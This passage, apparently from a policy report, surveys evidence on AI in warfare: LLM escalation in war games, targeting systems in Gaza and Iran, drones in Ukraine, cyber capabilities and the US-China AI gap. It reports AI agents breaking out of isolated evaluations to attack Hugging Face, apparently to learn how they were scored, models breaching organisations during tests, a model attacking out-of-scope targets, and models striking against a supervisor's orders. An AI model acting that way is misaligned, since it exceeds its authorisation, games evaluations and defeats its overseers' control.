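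The advice also depended on the country. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. A quarter of the China answers they reviewed mentioned the country's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

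A more practical problem for an official is that the models often gave different answers to the same question, which an official who asked only once might never discover. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

Jensen and colleagues also asked models whether a country should cooperate with a nuclear arms control agreement. Z.ai's GLM and Google's Gemini rejected cooperation in about 70 percent of their answers, while Baidu's ERNIE supported it in 59 percent. But when the researchers repeated a few of these questions and added "None of the above" as an option, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. The original rejection rates were therefore high partly because models could not choose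 conditional cooperation.

### How prompts change the advice

Earlier experiments also found that models escalate, but they tested models that are now obsolete. Rivera and co-authors (2024) tested five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, a single model played eight countries for 14 days. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

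Lamparth and co-authors (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The comparison is valuable because most of these experiments don't include people. Jensen and colleagues, for instance, have 380,000 model answers but no expert answers to compare them with.

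Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether a user could make a model escalate less. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small open model, Mistral-7B, starting from a situation without a war or cyberattack. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tried several short additions to the instructions and a lower "temperature", which makes a model's answers less random. They ran each version ten times.

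| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The ten simulations without any change contained about six nuclear actions in total, while those with the request to consider de-escalation contained none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that a simple precaution can help. But the score measures only escalation, not whether a country achieved its aims, so an adviser that always recommended giving in would score very well.

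The wording of a scenario can make a model more aggressive as well as more cautious. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about sovereignty over Greenland and found that all escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one case, Mistral Large 3 reached the highest escalation score while playing the United States, yet told few detectable lies. It justified its moves in legal and institutional language, which a reader might find more persuasive than an open threat.

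Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects when they added sentences in which they stated that the country's survival was at stake and suggested a strategic nuclear strike. The additions significantly increased nuclear recommendations in only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing a whole scenario may matter more than adding a sentence or two. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

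These experiments all test language models as advisers and do not predict what governments will do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president would also hear from generals and diplomats, and would fear dying. The danger is that a model narrows the options before they reach the president, or that a tired staff officer copies its recommendation into a briefing. Measuring this danger would require comparing officials' decisions with and without a model's advice in experiments.

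### What the public says about autonomous weapons

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when asked about them in general terms. Around the end of 2020, Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries for a campaign against such weapons. Ipsos told respondents that these weapons, unlike drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about using them in war. About 62 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. The question did not mention that an enemy might have the same weapons.

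In two survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different descriptions of the circumstances in which autonomous weapons would be developed or used. People were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons if told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons if told that this would protect American troops.

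Random assignment allows a survey to show cause and effect. Suppose 500 people read only about the weapon, while another 500 also read that a rival is building it. Support is 35 percent in the first group and 45 percent in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, because the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the mention of a rival must explain most of the gap. An ordinary poll cannot show this, because people who already fear China may also be more likely to support new weapons for other reasons.

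But Horowitz asked about one kind of weapon, years before most people had used a language model. Someone who wants the army to have the same drones as its enemy may still oppose a race to superintelligence, which could endanger their own country. Respondents also heard about the rival but not from anyone proposing a treaty. In a real political debate, they would probably hear from both sides.

Surveys of officers have mostly been about their trust in AI. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed officers at US war colleges and found that their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended partly on whether a human kept oversight. Measuring trust does not show how officers would respond to a rival's AI weapons, because an officer may distrust a weapon and still want it if the enemy has one.

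### Interviews with national security leaders

For OpenAI's February 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues spoke to 18 named people, including former White House and Pentagon officials, leaders of nuclear weapons laboratories, and economists. Some of them clearly felt pressure to race. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos National Laboratory, said the most important thing was "to get there first". Fitch's largely economic reason was that a country which quietly turned AI into fusion power or a $500 electric car could own the world economy.

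Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, was more concerned with whether armed forces can absorb the technology. He compared them to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If he is right, a government that fears a rival should worry less about which country develops the best model and more about whose armed forces change their training, procurement and habits fastest. Many of the interviewees also saw adoption as decisive.

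The interviews show how some experienced people think, but not how common their views are. Pruet and colleagues do not publish a list of questions or a count of the answers. The interviewees are nearly all from the American security establishment or American research institutions, and one is OpenAI's own chief economist. OpenAI also has an interest in governments seeing frontier AI as essential to national power. Similar interviews in Beijing would be at least as useful for judging whether the two countries are frightening each other into a race.

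### Does fear of a rival lead to racing?

Horowitz's experiments give the clearest evidence that it can, at least for support of particular weapons. The war games with rival teams are closer to the decision that governments face, but their designers usually write the fear into the scenario. If both teams start out believing that the first to reach AGI will dominate the world, it is unsurprising that they compete for it. The experiments with language models are weaker evidence still, because the instructions supply the fear and the models face no consequences.

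Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends on whether restraint by one country makes its rival less likely to race, but none of this work measures that. Researchers could test it by running the same war game many times and having the leading country visibly slow down in a randomly chosen half of the games. Suppose 80 percent of the teams playing the follower race when the leader races, but only 50 percent do when it slows down. Researchers would need about 40 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting even this large a difference, so RAND's 52 runs would be too few even if they had all used one scenario.

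Language models could play thousands of such games cheaply. But researchers would first have to show that the models respond to a rival's restraint as officials do. The models that Lamparth and co-authors tested responded to a crisis differently from the experts.

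## What current wars and cyber operations show

Armed forces have now used AI in several wars, so researchers can compare some predictions about it with events. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against dispersed command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Burdette and his six co-authors at RAND expect AI to favour large numbers of cheap weapons and to improve both hiding and finding. They expect the present mix of central and local command to survive, and AI to strengthen cyber defence in the long term.

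Most of the available figures come from armies and manufacturers, which like to report success. Outsiders have confirmed only a few of them.

### Cheap weapons in large numbers

RAND's argument about quantity uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. It measures a force's strength as the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* compares 300 superb aircraft with 950 cheap ones, where each superb aircraft is nine times as lethal as a cheap one. The superb force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap force has 950², or 902,500, so the cheap force wins.

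An aircraft that is one-ninth as effective therefore needs just over three times the numbers to win, and it is better value if it costs less than a third as much. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would. But the law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every enemy aircraft, which is untrue if the better aircraft can fire from beyond the range of the weaker ones.

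Paul Scharre (2026), a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, reports that Ukraine makes four million drones a year and that drones now cause most Russian casualties. In the Arabic edition of his essay, *خسارة حرب المستقبل* (2026), he writes that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days of war, although the United States controlled the air. Iran's attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft.

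Scharre cites estimates of $7,000 to $35,000 for an Iranian Shahed drone, and prices this low make such drones awkward to defend against.

| Interceptor | Price | Compared with a $35,000 drone | Compared with a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times as much | 571 times as much |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 times | 18 times |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 times | 2.1 times |

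A $4 million missile that saves a $300 million radar aircraft is good value, so judging by price alone is slightly unfair. Supply was the more serious problem. By June, the United States had used about half of its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which will take years to replace.

All this is good evidence that quantity matters, but weak evidence about AI. As Scharre notes, most drones still have a remote pilot or very simple automation, so they would have changed these wars even without AI.

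### Jamming and automated guidance

AI matters more once the enemy jams the radio link between drone and pilot. Many Ukrainian drones have terminal guidance, software that can fly them the last several hundred metres after the link fails. The pilot has already chosen the target, so such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that automated guidance had raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to about 1.3. These figures come from Ukrainian accounts rather than a controlled test.

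Ukraine's Hornet drone comes closer to autonomous attack. Weapons experts told the BBC that Ukraine launches Hornets towards an area more than 100 miles away, where the software finds and tracks Russian vehicles (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The Hornet fits the definition of an autonomous weapon if nobody approves each attack, but public reports do not establish how often an operator steps in. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks operators will remain necessary, because an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

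Ukraine's defence ministry logged more than 819,000 video-verified drone strikes in 2025, according to Gamereactor's *Ukraina sier at droner nå ødelegger over 80 % av fiendens mål*. This total does not show how well the AI works, because a video can prove that a drone hit something but not whether software guided it there. Units also earn points for verified strikes and exchange them for new equipment, which gives them a reason to film everything and perhaps to prefer targets that are easy to film.

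Russia has found a way around jamming that does not need AI. Its glide bombs now carry antennas with 16 elements instead of four, which help them separate real satellite signals from interference. Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua measured the effect from satellite images, as described in UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate*. In one area in 2025, bombs hit the tree lines where troops shelter only 1.3 times as often as random bombing would have, compared with about two to 3.5 times as often in another area in 2026. This is one of the few measurements from the war that do not rely on an army's claims. But it compares two different places, and Russian crews may have aimed at tree lines more often in the second.

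### How quickly opponents respond

The contest over long-range drones has the clearest dates. Ukraine flew almost 55 percent more interceptor drone sorties in March 2026 than in February, and by its own count, its interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May. Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, reports that Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones after the jet-powered ones appeared.

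Russia therefore needed about four months to field a large-scale answer to Ukraine's expansion. Ukraine has partly recovered since. Its General Staff claims that Ukraine shot down nearly 60 percent of one type of jet drone over three months, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. But fighter aircraft played a key role, and they cost far more to fly than interceptor drones. Russia's answer to jamming took longer. A Ukrainian soldier remembered glide bombs as a minor threat through 2024 and 2025, and the new antennas became common only around the end of 2025.

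Copying can also be quick. Russia has built tens of thousands of drones from Iranian designs. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's disclosure that an adversary linked to Iran had used its Claude model to try to target American naval forces. This is the company's own account, and it does not show that Claude helped. Still, a country without a frontier AI company could try to use the same family of models as the US military.

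These cases suggest that a lead in a particular weapon may last only months unless its owner keeps renewing it. RAND advises the United States to plan for adaptable enemies instead of counting on an unassailable first-mover advantage, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. Advocates of a decisive lead can reply that much better general AI would produce new weapons faster than rivals could counter them, though neither Russia nor Ukraine has AI advanced enough to test this claim.

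### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

The best-known decision-support systems in war are Israel's Gospel, which mainly suggested buildings to attack in Gaza, and Lavender, which marked people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a system of this kind had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas analysts used to find about 50 in Gaza in a year. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

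In April 2024, the magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the AI system Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though Israel did not attack everyone on the list.

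The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. No independent body has audited the system, so the error rate is still disputed. If the officers are right, a person formally approved each attack but had no time to find a mistake.

### American targeting in Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using advanced AI tools and said humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*.

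Central Command would not name the tools. Unnamed people familiar with the operations identified them as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which draws on more than 150 data sources, and Claude, which runs inside it (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). The Washington Post's sources said the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them, according to *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026). The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for strikes, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. No official has said how many of the targets struck were ones AI had suggested.

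Officers say AI saves them a great deal of time. Threat warnings now reach aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, whose author is a serving Air Force officer. The claim is plausible, since software can forward a message almost instantly, but nobody outside the military has checked it.

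The pace of the bombing is harder to attribute to AI. American forces hit over 5,500 targets in the first twelve days, according to Infobae's *EEUU confirma el uso de herramientas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), and over 13,000 in 38 days. The rate fell from 1,000 a day at the start to about 290 a day over the last 26 days, perhaps partly because planners had prepared the opening attacks in advance. Cooper said the assault was nearly double the scale of the 2003 attack on Iraq, but the number of aircraft and missiles available may explain as much of that difference as the software does.

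Hitting more targets did not win the war. Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces and that the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

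### Mistakes at machine speed

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while TRT World reports 175. A preliminary American inquiry reportedly found that officers had used outdated intelligence. The building had been separate from a neighbouring military base since 2016 but was still listed as a target in military databases. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and it is unclear whether AI failed to recognise the school or played no part in choosing it.

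Either way, the case shows that decision support can go wrong even when the model works correctly. If an old database lists a school as a barracks, software that sorts the database faster will also recommend striking the school sooner. At a constant error rate of 1 percent, an army that increases its strikes from 50 to 1,000 targets a day goes from one mistake every two days to ten a day, on average. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported similar fears from a September hearing in Washington.

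AI could in principle reduce errors, but the little evidence available is discouraging. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early Maven software reduced civilian harm in the years after the US military brought it to Somalia in December 2017. The US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year and keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the study cannot isolate the software's effect.

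Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A helicopter attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, though the US military rejected his claim. Maven's correct detection of the vehicle did not establish who was in it.

### Hiding, finding and command

RAND expects forces trying to hide to answer better sensors with better deception, including AI that directs decoys, sends false radio traffic and moves troops when no satellite is overhead. ScienceBlog reports a mathematical reason to think this will work. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means no known method can guarantee a perfect answer quickly in every case. For example, 20 radar contacts and 20 radio signals can be paired in about 2.4 billion billion ways. But an attacker rarely needs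 the perfect answer, and approximate methods often find one that is good enough.

Forces are currently easier to find than to hide near the front in Ukraine, where constant drone surveillance makes it hard for either side to gather troops. The Iranian case is less clear. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran could still strike. It may have hidden weapons well, repaired them or built new ones. Governments can also hide things by withholding data. Two American satellite companies stopped publishing detailed images of the war zone at Washington's request, according to the Arabic translator of Scharre's essay.

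China is preparing to directly attack the software an opponent uses to find targets. Defense One (2025) described tools that Chinese companies sell for testing whether false inputs can fool an AI model. The companies sell them for defence, but the same skills would help an army mislead an opponent's model.

RAND predicts that senior officers will keep setting goals while local units decide how to achieve them, because each level knows things the other doesn't. Ukraine's points system works this way. Headquarters decides how many points a hit is worth, and units decide how to achieve it. The US military used Maven to pool information centrally, and often redirected aircraft to new targets in flight. Both examples fit RAND's forecast, but armies divided decisions in similar ways long before AI.

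### Cyber attack and defence

Cyber attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND thinks AI could help defenders most by removing flaws before anyone uses the software. Whether defenders gain overall depends on which side improves faster. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each, the attacker has a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one. If AI removes 90 of the flaws, that chance falls to 40 percent. But if AI also raises the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw to 20 percent, the chance of finding at least one rises back to 89 percent.

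Public tests of AI models' cyber capabilities mostly measure attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models did better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend predicted. In September, it reported on simulations with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra whose cyber safeguards were switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These results do not show how often such attacks would succeed against a defended military network.

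Anthropic and OpenAI gave security specialists early access to their strongest cyber models so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Scharre cites an estimate by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that comparable abilities will be freely available 12 to 18 months after April 2026. That may not be enough time for the many hospitals and utilities that are slow to update their software.

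### Attacks that nobody ordered

AI agents also broke into real organisations in 2026 without being instructed to. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), by the research group METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

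No government ordered these attacks, so the threat of retaliation could not have prevented them. A threat might persuade a government to supervise its AI companies more closely, but it cannot deter an AI agent that is acting without its developers' knowledge.

Accidents also weaken deterrence against deliberate attacks. Suppose a state would gain 5 from an attack and lose 10 if the victim retaliated, and the victim retaliates 80 percent of the time. The expected loss is 8, so the state holds back. If the victim begins to excuse half of the attacks it would have answered because they might be accidents, the expected loss falls to 4 and attacking becomes worthwhile. But a victim that excuses nothing will sometimes punish a government for an accident.

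Establishing who caused an AI incident can take days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Those four days of uncertainty mattered little between two companies, but a similar delay could be dangerous if the victim were a missile-warning network during a crisis. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a stray agent inside a rival's laboratory could also look like the start of a sabotage campaign. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September might help if each government believes the other's explanation.

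### No war yet between two leading AI powers

None of these wars pits two powers with frontier AI against each other. The United States and Israel were far stronger than their opponents before they used any AI. Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, but neither builds the most advanced models, and much of their competition is in production, antennas and engines. China could jam American communications, attack satellites and data centres, and feed false information to American software on a scale that Iran could not.

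So nobody knows how well a system such as Maven would work under serious attack. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that research on AI and strategic stability has concentrated on the benefits of working systems, with little study of what happens when an enemy disrupts them. Two well-equipped opponents might cancel out each other's advantages, or one might discover in the first hours that its AI was much better or much more fragile than it had believed.

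## How large the technological lead is and how long it lasts

The United States is far ahead of China in AI chips and roughly half a year ahead in AI models. China is ahead in making drones and ships in large numbers. How well each country's armed forces use AI is harder to measure, and nobody has a good figure for it.

### Chips and compute

Analysts compare countries' computing power by estimating how many AI chips each country's companies have and how fast those chips are. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a 2026 podcast essay from 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. If China doubled its total every year, it would take four years to reach the present American level.

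This estimate is rough. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other Asian countries, so they can use more computing power than the chips in China provide.

### The best models

Testers usually express the gap between models in months. They take a new Chinese model and look up when an American model first did as well. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, treats models like pupils and tasks like exam questions. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

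1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. In May 2026, it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 percent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 39 percent of the time.

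*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Newer results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects research on models that anyone can download.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
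|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | about 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
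| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |

Developers' own tests make the gap look smaller. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, whereas CAISI, which also used non-public tests, put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because researchers who want to keep their tests private may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers.

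Expressing the gap as a percentage can be more misleading than expressing it in months, because strong models all score near the maximum on easy tests. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that it had closed almost completely. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 78 and 44 percent on a non-public programming test.

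Models can also differ in important abilities even when the lag between them is small. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. However, in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, but many real organisations are also poorly defended.

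### Why the lag of open models is not China's lag

The lag of open models is an imperfect measure of China's lag. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, but Epoch AI also lists closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and open American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The lag of open models shows how soon anyone, including Iran or a criminal gang, can run a model as good as today's best closed one. Even a model months behind can do damage. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

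A country's lag depends on which models its government can use. China can download any open model, whoever made it, so it cannot be further behind than the best open models when both are measured on the same tests and dates. It may be closer to the frontier if its companies or armed forces keep better models private. Epoch AI's average lags are 7 months for Chinese models and 4 months for open ones, but these averages cover different periods, so they do not contradict this limit.

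Release dates also distort estimates of the lead. Suppose an American company tests a finished model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good model four months later, after one month of testing. The releases are four months apart, but the American company had its model six months before the Chinese company did.

### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

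A follower can learn a lot from published research without repeating the leader's failed experiments. But it needs people who can use that research, and China has many of them. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degree at a Chinese university, and a growing number stay in China for their careers.

Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, may be another important source of Chinese progress, although several of the companies deny using it this way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest attacks. One possible reason is that American models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers has few good examples to learn from.

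Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A rival could steal the leader's whole model, but with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

American companies can lengthen their lead by guarding their models more closely and hiding the models' reasoning. They also have more money for chips, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But the American companies' income comes largely from selling access to their models, which also lets competitors copy the models' answers.

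### Have export controls worked?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China's own factories have not made up the difference. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. For 2024, analysts had expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20s, a chip it had weakened to comply with the controls.

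The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell it to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The seller may send China at most half as much H200 computing power as it sells to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer may not use them for military purposes. If Nvidia sold a million H200s at home, the cap would allow 500,000 for China, two and a half times Kessler's figure for Huawei. The number that arrives also depends on Beijing, which has discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips.

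The controls have clearly made chips scarcer in China, but their effect on Chinese models is less certain. No Chinese model led Epoch AI's index between 2023 and 2025. But AISI found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while the controls were in force. The gap might have closed completely without them, but there is no way to test this.

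The best recent evidence that export controls matter concerns rented chips. The Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, then delayed new releases, while data centres in the region had computing power to spare. It forecasts that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies also prevent distillation. The article relies on other outlets' reports, but closing the rental market plausibly hurts companies that depended on it. The controls also encourage China to replace American chips. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which could make future controls less effective.

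Supporters of the controls seldom say how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so the answer matters for safety. In Gan's model, a leader six months ahead could stop for up to a year before its rival caught up. But a six-month lead also keeps the rival interested in racing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

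### From a model to an armed force

No index measures how well armed forces use AI, so researchers look at contracts, exercises and wars. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 2,900 Chinese military contracts related to AI from 2023 and 2024. Contracts show what an army is trying to buy, but not whether its units can use it. Unlike China, the United States has used AI targeting software in a large war, so its officers probably have more practical experience, though this does not show how either force would do against the other.

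Software can reach soldiers quickly. In January 2026, the Pentagon set a target of making new AI models available to its staff within 30 days of their public release. Major weapons take far longer. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that large programmes expected to take almost 12 years to deliver a first usable version. A seven-month lead in AI models could easily disappear in that time.

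A country with better AI models can still have a worse-equipped army if its forces are slower to adopt them. Suppose the United States gets a model seven months before China gets an equally good one, but US forces take 18 months to put it to use and China's take six. China's forces would then be using their model five months before US forces were using theirs.

Political scientists have found similar patterns with older technologies. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required a lot of reorganisation. Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies were better at using carriers in large groups. One reason was that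 Britain's air force had controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period.

Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He attributes the rise of the United States before the First World War partly to the spread of machine tools through many American industries, even though Germany led in chemicals. The United States had trained many ordinary engineers who could use these tools. For AI, the equivalent would be enough people throughout the armed forces and industry who can adapt a model to their own work, as well as a few brilliant laboratories. Ding also finds that China is weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it, so slow adoption could hold back China as well as the United States.

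An army also needs enough weapons for its software to control. Ferguson reports that a December 2025 Pentagon plan aimed to raise production to 300,000 military drones by 2027. Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026. The American target is less than a tenth of Ukrainian output even on Scharre's lower figure of four million a year. Ferguson gives 8 to 15 million for China, but he links to statistics on DJI, which mainly makes civilian drones. His number is therefore better evidence of industrial capacity than of military strength. China's advantage is greater still in shipbuilding, where US Navy intelligence estimated in a 2023 slide that it had about 230 times America's capacity, although most Chinese shipyards build merchant ships.

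### Could a short lead grow?

Advocates of a decisive lead reply that a lead of months could be enough once AI does most AI research. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with 16 times the computing power could run many more of them. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents may already be an early stage of AI improving AI. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It said it could not tell from the narrower gap it had measured whether open models would match those jumps.

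Having 16 times the computing power currently gives a lead of only about half a year, which suggests that chips alone do not determine the pace of progress. The follower's own AI would speed up the follower's research too. So far, the measured gaps show no clear trend towards a runaway lead. The October estimate of the gap in cyber skills is higher than AISI's July estimate, but it uses different tests.

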